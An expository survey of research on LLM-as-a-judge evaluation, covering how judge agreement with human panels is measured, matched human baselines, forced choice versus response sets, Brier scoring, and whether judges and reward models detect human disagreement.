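The two panels followed different procedures, so the judge's closer agreement with the experts doesn't establish that it shares their tastes. The crowdworkers rated once, anonymously, while the experts rated twice and could see one another's earlier scores the second time. Krippendorff's alpha among the experts was 0.41 in the first round, below the crowdworkers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. The experts' final ratings thus partly reflect their having seen one another's scores. Narayanan does not identify the cause of the gap or argue that either panel is right. The experiment also covers only one dataset, one family of models and one prompt, partly because few datasets contain separate ratings of the same items by two groups.

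Some evidence suggests that crowdworkers differ from other raters outside SummEval too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels for small samples of texts from 14 papers. On average, language models agreed with three human coders more closely than crowdworkers did (alpha of 0.33 against 0.20), but crowdworkers agreed more closely in three of the papers. This gap is much smaller than the one in SummEval. Other choices of panel, such as the raters' country, can matter too.

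Agreement with the same experts can also vary with the wording of the criteria. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with SummEval's experts. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but agreement on fluency was worse than chance, with an alpha of −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. The researchers suspect that their rubric caused this, because it asked for text without formatting problems and every summary in SummEval is in lower case. Narayanan's judge had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts on fluency. Part of the difference may come from the measures, since alpha falls when a judge scores every summary too low and correlation does not.

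Haldar and colleagues then trained simple statistical models to predict the experts' fluency ratings from the judges' internal activity just before scoring. These predictions had an alpha of 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. The judges' internal activity therefore contained information about fluency that was missing from their scores. A model that agrees poorly with a panel may still be able to distinguish what the panel distinguishes.

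### How pooled labels flatter a judge

Suppose six people score a set of essays, and any two people's scores have a correlation of 0.5. Part of each person's score reflects something they all respond to, and the rest is individual. If we average five people's scores, much of the individual part cancels out, and the sixth person's correlation with that average is about 0.65. If we replace the sixth person with a judge that is exactly as good, its correlation with the average is also about 0.65. The people's correlation with one another is only 0.5, so the judge appears better than a human.

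*What Users Cannot See* (2026) used two language models to score emotional support and compared their scores with the average of two expert raters. The models agreed with that average at least moderately well on every measure, with kappas from 0.63 to 0.72. On one measure, whether a chatbot endorses what the user says, the experts' kappa with each other was only 0.40. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the models outperformed the experts, because averaging reduces individual variation.

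Other researchers still make the mismatched comparison. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 between its judges and labels combined from five experts, and describes this agreement as comparable to that between individual experts. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) instead compared its judge with one rater at a time and found a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.76 between raters. Zheng and colleagues also used individual votes, so pooling does not explain why GPT-4 agreed with people on MT-Bench more often than people agreed with one another.

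Another solution is to put people in the judge's position. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) set aside one rater, took the median of the others' ratings, and measured how well the absent rater agreed with that median. They repeated this for every rater and calculated a single alpha from all the results. This alpha is the matched human baseline, which measures people against the same kind of target as the judge.

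The team applied it to three collections of ratings from software engineering:

- 1,163 short summaries of computer code, each with three raters
- 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers record what they changed and why, each with six raters
- 124 pieces of Java code, which nine students rated for readability

Each collection came from an earlier study that had tested several LLM judges, and He and colleagues re-examined the best judge from each. On readability, the best judge was Mistral Large, whose alpha with the pooled label was 0.28. The students' alpha with one another was 0.23, so the judge seemed slightly better than a student. It no longer has an advantage when compared with the matched human baseline of 0.40, although the humans' lead is not statistically significant.

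The matched baseline is still approximate. With three raters, the held-out person is compared with the median of only two ratings, which is hardly steadier than a single rating. The judge's target is also slightly easier to match, because it includes one more rating.

A deeper limitation is that the baseline measures how typical a rater is of the panel. Someone who often dissents for good reasons agrees poorly with everyone else and lowers the baseline, which makes the judge look better by comparison. The Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025 to decide whether a model can replace a member of a panel, has the same limitation. It holds out each person in turn and checks whether the model is about as close to the others as that person was, with an allowance in the model's favour, so the easiest person to beat is the one the others disagree with most. *Disentangling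 MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed on one task by succeeding against two of three people.

### Why judges seem to do best on divided items

A judge might be most useful where people disagree, if it could weigh the considerations better than any one person. Some results seem to support this. He et al. grouped items by how much the raters disagreed. When all three raters gave a code summary different scores for how adequately it covered the code, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. The matched human baseline was close to zero for both.

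Much of the judge's advantage over individual raters on divided items comes from how researchers select those items. Suppose three raters give a summary 1, 3 and 5. The median is 3, and a judge that gives 3 matches it exactly. Each rater, however, is compared with the median of the other two. The rater who gave 1 is compared with 4, and the rater who gave 5 is compared with 2, so both miss by three points. These two are bound to do badly because the summary was classed as divided on the basis of how far apart their scores were, while the judge's score played no part in the selection.

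To measure this effect, the team used a human rater as the judge. They set one rater aside, used the other two to decide which summaries were divided, and compared the set-aside rater with those two. The set-aside rater beat the matched baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo, on the same summaries and against the same two raters, beat it by 0.26 and 0.30. Because a human rater also beats this baseline, and by more, GPT-4-turbo's margins are no evidence that it is better than human raters.

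The commit messages had six raters, so the team could use three to select the messages that raters disagreed on and the other three for the comparison. GPT-4 had seemed much better than people at judging how well such messages explained the reason for a change, with an alpha of 0.63 against 0.40 between raters. But the matched baseline was 0.57, and GPT-4's lead was only 0.03 when separate groups were used for selection and comparison. It kept a statistically significant lead of 0.07 when the team compared it with individual raters one at a time. GPT-4 may have judged the messages better, but a judge that gives middling scores will also be closer to most people than they are to one another.

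Stronger models did not clearly improve the results. The table shows each judge's alpha with the pooled label over all items, for five of the nine comparisons by He and colleagues. "Earlier judge" is the best judge from the original study.

| Task | Matched human baseline | Earlier judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of code summaries, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
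| Adequacy of code summaries, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

All three newer models were significantly below the human baseline in every row. The original researchers had found that the prompts worked best with older models, which may have put the newer models at a disadvantage. CodeVisionary, in which several copies of a smaller model discuss a score, was one exception among the other judges. Its alpha on readability was 0.52, above the human baseline of 0.40, though the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

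The shortfall was clearest on items where people agreed. For 305 of the Java summaries, every rater gave the same adequacy score, and the three newer models' alphas on these were between 0.58 and 0.68. Differences of taste among the raters can't explain that result.

For teams that need a single number, He and colleagues propose a score on which 0 means no closer to individual raters than random scoring and 1 means as close as people are to one another. The more closely people agree on an item, relative to random scoring, the more weight it gets. If every score from 1 to 5 is equally common in the data, an item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of zero. A judge's ratings of the most divided items therefore don't affect its score. This is sensible if the aim is to find judges that get clear cases right, but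 the score doesn't measure how they treat disagreement. He and colleagues recommend that people continue to review divided items.

### When the majority rejects the official answer

Raw agreement can mislead even when people and models face the same target. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied pairs of sentences in which only one is supposed to be grammatically acceptable. Linguists use such pairs to test language models, and the official answers are sometimes wrong or doubtful. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, choosing the more natural sentence. On 19 pairs, no more than half chose the official answer.

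Three recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, judged the same pairs. They agreed with the majority of a held-out group of people on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than the majority verdict of five people did (93%). But they rejected the official answer on only 9% to 20% of the pairs where the held-out group did not support it, while a single person did so on 47%. The models nearly always chose the official answer, which leads to high overall agreement when most people usually support that answer.

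In one pair, the official answer is that "James is pleasant to flee from" is acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" is not. People split evenly. The researchers used the models to check the pairs in seven ways, including ratings of each sentence and a vote among the three models, and the official answer passed all seven checks.

A single person is not a very good checker either, since most of the pairs one person flagged had majority support. The English figures are also rough because they are based on only 19 rejected answers. The gap was smaller on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, where the models caught 38% to 46% of the rejected answers and one person caught 50%.

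However, the models tended to make mistakes on the same pairs. Tang and Qu tested ten other language models on pairs whose official answer people supported. Accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs that their main LLM checker flagged than on those it accepted. One flagged pair used the French word *copinages* in one sentence and the English loanword *plugs* in the other. Eleven of twelve native speakers preferred *copinages*, but six of the seven LLM checks did not. Removing such pairs from a test would remove evidence of where language models differ from people and make the models seem more humanlike than they are.

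### Forced choice and response sets

So far, every rater has had to pick exactly one option, which researchers call forced choice. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable for an item. A rater who thinks a sarcastic remark could fairly count as either toxic or not toxic can then select both.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that forced choice can lead developers to select the wrong judge. Their model of how people produce ratings, which also appears in an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates what people think from what they record:

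O = F(Eθ)

The formula works from right to left. θ (theta) lists the response sets that people would give if they were careful, with the share of people who hold each one. E is a table of the probabilities of slips, such as overlooking an option. Multiplying θ by E gives the response sets that people would actually record. F is a table of the probabilities that people choose each option when they may choose only one. Multiplying that result by F gives O, the shares of forced choices that researchers observe. E describes the noise in people's disagreement, and θ describes the variation that remains without it.

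Suppose that 30% of people regard only "toxic" as a reasonable label for a remark, 30% regard only "not toxic" as reasonable, and 40% accept both. If nobody makes a slip, the forced choices depend on what the last 40% do. Let p be the probability that someone who accepts both picks "toxic". Then

share choosing "toxic" = 0.3 + 0.4p

share choosing "not toxic" = 0.3 + 0.4(1 − p)

If people always pick "not toxic" when both labels seem reasonable, p is 0, and they choose "not toxic" by 70% to 30%. An LLM judge might produce the same response sets in the same proportions across repeated runs, but always pick "toxic" in those cases. Its p is 1, and it chooses "toxic" by 70% to 30%. The majority labels are opposite even though the people and the judge agree on which labels are reasonable.

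Raters' slips can change the result further. Suppose people who accept both labels pick each one half of the time, so that the forced choices would split evenly. If a tenth of this 40% overlook "toxic" and record only "not toxic", the recorded response sets become 30% only "toxic", 34% only "not toxic" and 36% both. The forced choices are then 48% "toxic" and 52% "not toxic", so the tie becomes a majority for "not toxic".

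Researchers can't tell from forced choices alone which labels people consider reasonable. A result of 30% "toxic" and 70% "not toxic" could come from the people in the example, 70% of whom accept "toxic" as a reasonable label, or from people who each accept only one label, in which case only 30% accept "toxic". A company that wants to hide any remark that at least half of its users could reasonably call toxic would hide the remark in the first case but not in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that whenever there are more possible response sets than options, infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced choices.

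To estimate the practical effect, the team used 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models. They chose the best judge for each task by various measures of agreement, then checked how well it did jobs a developer might need, such as deciding which outputs to block or estimating how common a property like toxicity is. Judges chosen by standard forced-choice measures performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen by the team's measure, which uses response sets.

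The 31% is a worst case and depends on an assumption about how often, and in which direction, people resolve doubt when forced to choose. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers did not know the human response sets. They instead tried a range of values for the probability that a person who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They could measure this probability for the language models by asking for both forced choices and response sets. On one task, judging the fluency of summaries, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models, so models resolve the same kind of doubt differently.

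The remedies are fairly easy to adopt. Developers can add a "maybe" option and clearly instruct raters to use it when both answers are reasonable. They can also ask for response sets, although this takes raters more effort. For datasets that already have forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items was enough to estimate F and choose judges nearly as well as with complete response sets. This estimate assumes that everyone who accepts the same options chooses among them in the same way. That may be wrong for toxicity, because people targeted by a remark might choose "toxic" when in doubt while others give the speaker the benefit of the doubt, and an average F would hide this difference.

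### Scoring a sixty–forty split

The same ambiguity affects the comparison in which 60 of 100 people chose answer A and 40 chose answer B. Perhaps 60 people found only A acceptable and 40 found only B acceptable. Or perhaps 30 accepted only A, 10 accepted only B, and the other 60 accepted both and split evenly between them. Shipping A would give 40 people an unacceptable answer in the first case and 10 in the second.

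Even if we take the votes at face value, the way researchers score a judge affects which judge looks best. A judge that always answers "A" matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. Another judge might imitate the panel by answering "A" with probability 0.6 and "B" with probability 0.4. It matches a random person when both say A or both say B:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Imitating the panel therefore lowers agreement from 60% to 52%. Two people drawn independently from a large population with this split would also agree 52% of the time. The judge that always chooses "A" agrees with people more often than they agree with one another, even when researchers compare it with individuals, because it never gives the answer that 40% of them prefer. GPT-4's lead of 85% to 81% on MT-Bench could have arisen this way, even if GPT-4 is no better than a person at recognising good answers.

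The order changes if judges state probabilities and researchers use the Brier score, a measure that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each vote, it takes the probability that the judge gave to A, subtracts 1 if the person chose A or 0 if the person chose B, and squares the result. Lower averages are better. A judge that gives A a probability of 1 has no penalty for the 60 votes for A and a penalty of 1 for each of the 40 votes for B, so its average is 0.40. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.6 scores

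0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

No other probability would give a lower average on these votes, but the judge gets this average only if it reports the 0.6. If it instead answers just "A" or "B" at random in those proportions, and researchers treat each answer as certain, its average is 0.48, which is worse than always saying "A".

The logarithmic penalty used to train reward models has the same property when developers train on the individual votes. Neither measure requires more than one vote per comparison. Over many comparisons, a judge that reports accurate probabilities will tend to have the lowest average penalty, whereas counting matches rewards a judge for always choosing the more popular answer.

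The Brier score still depends on the panel. If another panel of 100 people preferred B by 60 to 40, the judge that reported 0.6 for A would score 0.28, and the judge that was certain of A would score 0.60. A judge that reported 0.4 for A would get the best possible score on this panel, but would score 0.28 on the original one.

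## Whether judges notice that people disagree

If a panel splits 60 to 40 in favour of answer A, a judge gets the best Brier score by giving A a probability of 0.6. It can do this reliably only if something in the question or the answers indicates that people will split. Most judges name a winner, call a tie or give a score instead of stating a probability. If these judges respond to disagreement, their verdicts should differ on items that divide people, for example by including more ties or smaller gaps between scores.

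### Winners on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 whether language model judges detect disagreement among people, using the two datasets in which they had studied its causes. They used the judge prompt from Arena-Hard and counted how often the judge named a winner.

| People's ratings of the pair | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
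| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Preferred opposite answers | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly preferred opposite answers | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often when people disagreed, but the samples were small (147 divided pairs and 298 agreed ones), so the gap could be due to chance, and it disappeared for the pairs on which people disagreed most strongly. The judge could call ties, and did so most often when people did too. Its verdicts therefore reflected whether people saw much difference between the answers, but not whether they agreed about which was better.

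Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call a tie when preferences are likely to diverge. That is debatable, because a tie may match nobody's view when a panel is strongly divided. But a judge with only three options (A, B or tie) cannot report a split. A developer who reads "A is better" can't tell whether everyone would agree or half the users would object.

### Refusals and clarifying questions

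If a judge picked winners at random when people disagree about which of two answers is better, its choices would roughly cancel out over a long test. A judge that always leans the same way will push some chatbots up the ranking and others down. Zhang and colleagues found such a lean in pairs where people disagreed and one answer did what the user asked while the other refused. The judge preferred the compliant answer in 68% of these pairs and the refusal in 18%, and called the rest ties.

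The judge also favoured some refusals over others. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time against refusals that didn't. Those that criticised the user's request or values won 65% of the time, and those that plainly stated an inability to comply lost 71% of the time. If a company decided that its chatbot should briefly refuse whenever a substantial minority of people would want it to, the judge would mark the chatbot down for following that policy.

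These percentages don't prove that the judge was biased towards compliance. If three of the four raters usually preferred the answer that complied, the judge may just have sided with the majority, though the effect for the company is the same either way.

Ambiguous requests gave a similar result. A chatbot can ask what the user means or give an answer that covers several readings. Zhang and colleagues consider both strategies valid, but when they had a judge score responses to underspecified prompts, answers covering several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10 and clarifying questions averaged 6.94. They did not collect human ratings of these responses, and people may prefer the longer answers too. The set-up also puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because a question helps only after the user replies and the chatbot uses the reply, and the judge scored the response before then.

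### Twenty-five ratings for each answer

Four or five raters per item give only a rough idea of how divided people are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 25 per item. It introduced Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,000 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations with chatbots, and collected human judgments on 50 requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. For each request, people rated 15 answers from 1 to 5 (18,750 ratings in total) and compared 10 pairs of answers (12,500 comparisons).

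Jiang and colleagues then compared people's average ratings with scores from 56 language models (based on the probability the model assigned to each answer), six reward models and four LLM judges, including GPT-4o. The correlation was clearly lower on the answers that divided people most, and also on answers that people rated about equally highly.

However, correlation falls whenever the range of scores narrows, even if the judge is just as accurate as before. Suppose people's average ratings vary across answers with a standard deviation of 1, and a judge's scores equal those averages plus a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is

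1 / √(1² + 1²) = 0.71

Now keep only answers whose averages are close together, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge's errors are the same size, but the correlation is

0.5 / √(0.5² + 1²) = 0.45

This affects the comparison of similar answers, because the team created that subset by removing answers with unusually high or low ratings. It also affects the divided answers, though less obviously. The team ranked answers by Shannon entropy, which is 0 if all 25 people give the same score and at most 2.32, if they spread evenly over the five scores. Evenly spread ratings average 3. An answer that averages 4.8 can't have high entropy, because nearly everyone must have given it a 5. Selecting the most divided answers therefore tends to select answers with middling averages.

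Average ratings are also less precise when raters disagree. If 25 ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average has a standard error of about 0.28, compared with about 0.10 if they are split roughly equally between 4s and 5s. No judge can correlate well with averages that would shift noticeably if another 25 people rated the answers. The smallest subset, the top 2% of 750 answers, also contains only 15 answers.

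Jiang and colleagues report that other ways of choosing the subsets gave consistent results, but the objection applies to any method that selects evenly divided items. A matched human baseline, like the one He and colleagues used, would help, because a narrow range would also lower the correlation between a held-out person and the rest of the panel.

Their measures of disagreement have problems of their own. Entropy ignores how far apart scores are, so a panel split between 4 and 5 counts as exactly as divided as one split between 1 and 5. For pairs of answers, the team used

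disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular answer + half of the ties) / all votes

An even split gives 0.5, but so does a panel where everyone calls a tie. The pairs that look most divided may therefore include some where people agreed the answers were equally good.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts (2026)* reports human agreement alongside the judge's. Five people rated each turn of a conversation. The judge's agreement with the shared rating was 0.38 when three or four people gave the same rating and 0.34 when only two did, so it was mediocre in both cases and only slightly worse when people were divided. Agreement among the people fell much further, from 0.69 to 0.47, as expected, because the turns were grouped by how many people agreed.

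Comparing a judge with human raters is uninformative when the raters agree very little. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a variant of the Alternative Annotator Test for cases where no group of people has rated all the same items. This variant allows a judge a larger margin when people disagree more. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once agreement among people fell below 0.1, so the paper recommends using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

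The drop in Infinity-Chat therefore doesn't establish that judges are worse on divided items. Even a perfect correlation would not show that a judge responds to disagreement, because the team compared judges' scores with people's average ratings. A judge could match every average and still give a 3 both to an answer that everyone finds mediocre and to one that half of people love and half hate.

### Newer models on texts that divide people

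Studies from 2026 have tested much stronger models, mostly on classifying texts rather than on choosing between chatbot answers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* had 13 models apply the coding instructions of 14 political science studies to 100 texts each. Three doctoral students coded the same texts. To measure disagreement among the models, the researchers used

2p(1 − p)

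where p is the share of models that give a text the label in question. The result is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In the seven studies where the students agreed with one another best, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the students were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. The other seven studies gave nearly the same figures. Most of the models also changed their labels more readily after small changes in the prompt when a text had divided the students.

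Disagreement among models is thus a useful sign that a text is hard for people too, but the signal is small. A disagreement score of 0.26 requires only two of 13 models to differ from the rest. On a typical text that split the students, most models still chose the same label.

Much of this disagreement came from unclear instructions. One task was to decide whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. After the researchers rewrote the definitions and added rules for mixed cases, Krippendorff's alpha among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the newer models also agreed more with the students. The study therefore shows that models split where a rule is ambiguous. It doesn't show whether they would also split over the pet question in MultiPref, which people answer differently because of their values.

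A single model can also signal doubt if it has an option to do so. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions, such as whether the opinion follows a law's text or its purpose. Three people with legal training answered the same questions. Both the models and the people could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Every model, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, chose "Hard to Say" more often when the people had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three had given different answers.

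When three people each choose a different one of the three options, exactly one of them has chosen "Hard to Say". The models may have been responding to the same thing as that person, such as an opinion that barely touches on the question, rather than to any sign that the other two would disagree. Still, they differed markedly from the 2024 judge, which could have called more ties on divided pairs but did not. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since "hard to say" describes doubt better than "tie" does.

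When two LLM judges disagree about an answer, people often agree about it. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two LLM judges and two people decided whether answers to riddles were correct. The people disagreed on 27% of the answers that divided the judges, 8.4 times the rate for answers on which the judges agreed. They agreed on the other 73%, so at least one judge was probably wrong about those. The judges could also be wrong when they agreed, since they shared about two-thirds of their errors. Each judge rejected more than a quarter of the answers that people had accepted as valid alternatives to the expected one. Reasonable people might well differ over such answers, but the judges often both rejected them.

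Disagreement between models may also become a weaker sign that people disagree as models become more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that models and readers picked out of texts. On its scale, agreement was 0.040 between two readers, 0.056 between two models from 2024, and 0.178 between two models from 2026. A set of recent models could therefore agree almost unanimously on a choice that readers differ widely on. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that labels varied much more between models from different companies than between models from the same one, so a set of models from several companies is better at detecting disagreement.

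Asking judges about separate qualities may reveal more than asking them only which response is better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) studied pairs of responses chosen because LLM judges disagreed about the winner. Across 21 judges, agreement on the winner was 49.8%, but agreement on individual attributes, such as harmfulness and factual accuracy, averaged 84.3%. Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 divided cases, with 57.6% agreement on the winner and 92.8% on attributes. Many of these disagreements seem to be about how much each quality matters. If a judge reports that one answer is more accurate and the other easier to read, the developer can see that people are likely to disagree, which a verdict alone would not show. Some disagreements were about facts, however. When judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time about factual accuracy and 66.0% about whether the final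 answer was correct.

### Uncertainty and forecasts of disagreement

A judge may give answer A a probability of 50% because people disagree about which answer is better, or because it can't tell which one is right. If the answers are two poems in very different styles, 50% may be a well-founded prediction that half of people will prefer each. If they are two proofs in an obscure branch of mathematics, the judge may be unable to tell which is valid, even though every expert would choose the same one.

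Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that would remain however much one learned. For a judge, this is the disagreement within the panel. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited information, here about how the panel's votes divide. Collecting more ratings reduces only epistemic uncertainty. With enough information, a judge can therefore predict a 50-50 split with high confidence, while low confidence in a verdict does not by itself amount to predicting a split.

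*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested whether a version of GPT-5.6 could predict how people had labelled 3,113 pairs of sentences from ChaosNLI. In this dataset, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test, run in August 2026, scored each forecast by adding up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares for each label. For example, if people split 60, 30 and 10 percent and the model predicts 80, 15 and 5 percent, the error is 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.40.

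Even a perfect forecaster would have some error on this measure, since two random halves of the same 100 people differ by 0.158 on average. The model's error was about three times that difference, equivalent to putting roughly 24 of every 100 votes under the wrong label, compared with 8 for the random halves. Its stated confidence still averaged above 90 out of 100 and did not indicate which forecasts were wrong.

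Lail also tested the model on 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose biases he knew. The model read a description of each die, predicted the results of 100 rolls and stated its confidence.

| Information in the description | Average error | Stated confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The model reported the most confidence when it had no relevant information and little confidence when its forecasts were almost perfect. Lail tested only one model, and asking about confidence differently might produce more sensible answers. But if a developer had sent people only the items on which this model reported low confidence, the selection would have been no better than random.

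Lail's alternative is to ignore stated confidence and use ratings that people have already given to learn how far to trust the judge. The method treats the judge's forecast as if it were worth a certain number of human labels, λ (lambda). If q is the share that the judge predicts for a label, and c of the n people asked so far have chosen it, the combined estimate is

(λq + c) / (λ + n)

On ChaosNLI, each of the judge's forecasts was about as informative as five human labels. Suppose the judge predicts that 60% of people will say one sentence follows from the other, but only two of the ten people asked have said so. The estimate combining the forecast and the labels is (5 × 0.6 + 2) / (5 + 10), or 33%. With no human labels, it would be 60%.

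The method then divides the uncertainty about the next person's label into two parts:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among people + ignorance about the panel

Lail measures the total by the entropy of the combined estimate. The second part is how much one more label is expected to reveal about how the whole panel divides, and it shrinks as labels accumulate. A developer with a limited budget should have people label the items where this part is largest. If an item has a large first part and a small second part, people are already known to disagree on it, so further labels would mostly confirm the split.

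On ChaosNLI, choosing items by ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels worked nearly as well (14.3 units of error removed, compared with 15.0). The judge was about equally unfamiliar with every item, so its forecasts did little to help the method choose between them. So far, the evidence for the full method comes from the dice and from simulations.

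### The judge's probabilities over scores

Developers can also look for signs of disagreement in the probabilities behind a judge's score, if the model's provider makes them available. On a scale from 1 to 9, they record the probability the model assigns to each number at the point where it outputs the score. These probabilities form the judgment distribution, and its standard deviation measures how spread out it is. A judge that puts all the probability on 5 and a judge that puts half on 2 and half on 8 both have an average score of 5, but their standard deviations are 0 and 3.

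The spread is useful here only if it is larger on items that divide people. Wang and colleagues checked this by correlating the spread with that of human ratings. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with more than one human vote, the correlation for GPT-4o was between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on the prompt. On 1,000 HelpSteer2 answers, it was 0.24 for helpfulness, 0.32 for coherence and 0.36 for correctness. For complexity and verbosity, it was practically zero.

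These relationships are weak. People would have agreed about many of the answers that GPT-4o scored with a wide spread, and disagreed about many that it scored with a narrow one. The model was not trained or instructed to represent a population, so any relationship at all is perhaps surprising. Using the whole distribution instead of the top score brought GPT-4o's predictions somewhat closer to the range of human scores on HelpSteer2, but helped little with the preferences in MT-Bench.

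The spread is much narrower when a judge writes an explanation before giving its verdict. Once the model has written a paragraph in favour of A, it is almost certain to conclude that A is better. When GPT-4o chose between two answers in RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without a written explanation and 0.002 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The spread's correlation with human disagreement was already weak, and it fell much less. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's correlation was between 0.24 and 0.27 without an explanation and between 0.19 and 0.21 with one.

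The distribution also reflects patterns unrelated to quality or people's opinions, such as a bias towards multiples of five. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o gave a typical multiple of five a probability of 0.036 and its immediate neighbours 0.002. A graph of its scores would therefore have many separate peaks, but they would not represent groups of people with different opinions.

### Reward models that learn the spread

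Another approach is to train a model on people's disagreements. The simplest version trains a Bradley–Terry model on every vote instead of the pooled label, so a 60 to 40 split should get a probability close to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on preference labels from MultiPref. The model trained on pooled labels gave its preferred answer an average probability of 79% on pairs where people agreed and 80% on pairs where they were divided. When trained on every vote instead, it gave 67% and 66%. Training on individual votes made the model less confident on both kinds of pair but no better at telling them apart. To learn the right probability for a pair that splits people 60 to 40, a model has to recognise such pairs from their text, which this model mostly could not do.

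A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer only one score, so it predicts the same even split whether people are indifferent between two answers or have strong, opposing preferences.

Mean-variance reward models give each answer two numbers instead. For answer A, μA (mu) is the average reward across people and σA (sigma) is how much that reward varies from person to person. If rewards follow a bell curve, the difference between two answers does too, with

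mean = μA − μB

variance = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

The term with ρ (rho) is there because someone who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other. During training, Zhang and colleagues set ρ according to the share of raters who had called the pair a tie. They counted a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A, and they used the negatives of these thresholds for B. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of people giving that rating, and training brings these shares closer to the actual ones.

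If two answers, A and B, have equal averages and both sigmas are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of people will call a tie (taking ρ as 0 for simplicity). If both sigmas are 1.5, it predicts that 19% will call a tie, 24% will significantly prefer A, and 24% will significantly prefer B. A Bradley–Terry model would give A a 50% chance of being preferred in both cases.

To find divided pairs, the team calculated

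|μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB)

where λ is a weight that they tuned on separate examples. A low result means that the averages are close, that opinions of the answers vary widely, or both. The team measured detection by the probability that a randomly chosen pair with strong disagreement looks more divided to the model than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection 1.

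| Reward model | Accuracy on preferences, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, pooled labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Model predicting the share of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.648 |

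The standard reward models were slightly worse than guessing at detecting disagreement because they tended to give larger score gaps to pairs of answers that strongly divided people. The earlier mean-variance model ignored ties and treated slight and significant preferences alike. Using ties and preference strength improved both the detection of disagreement and the prediction of which answer people preferred.

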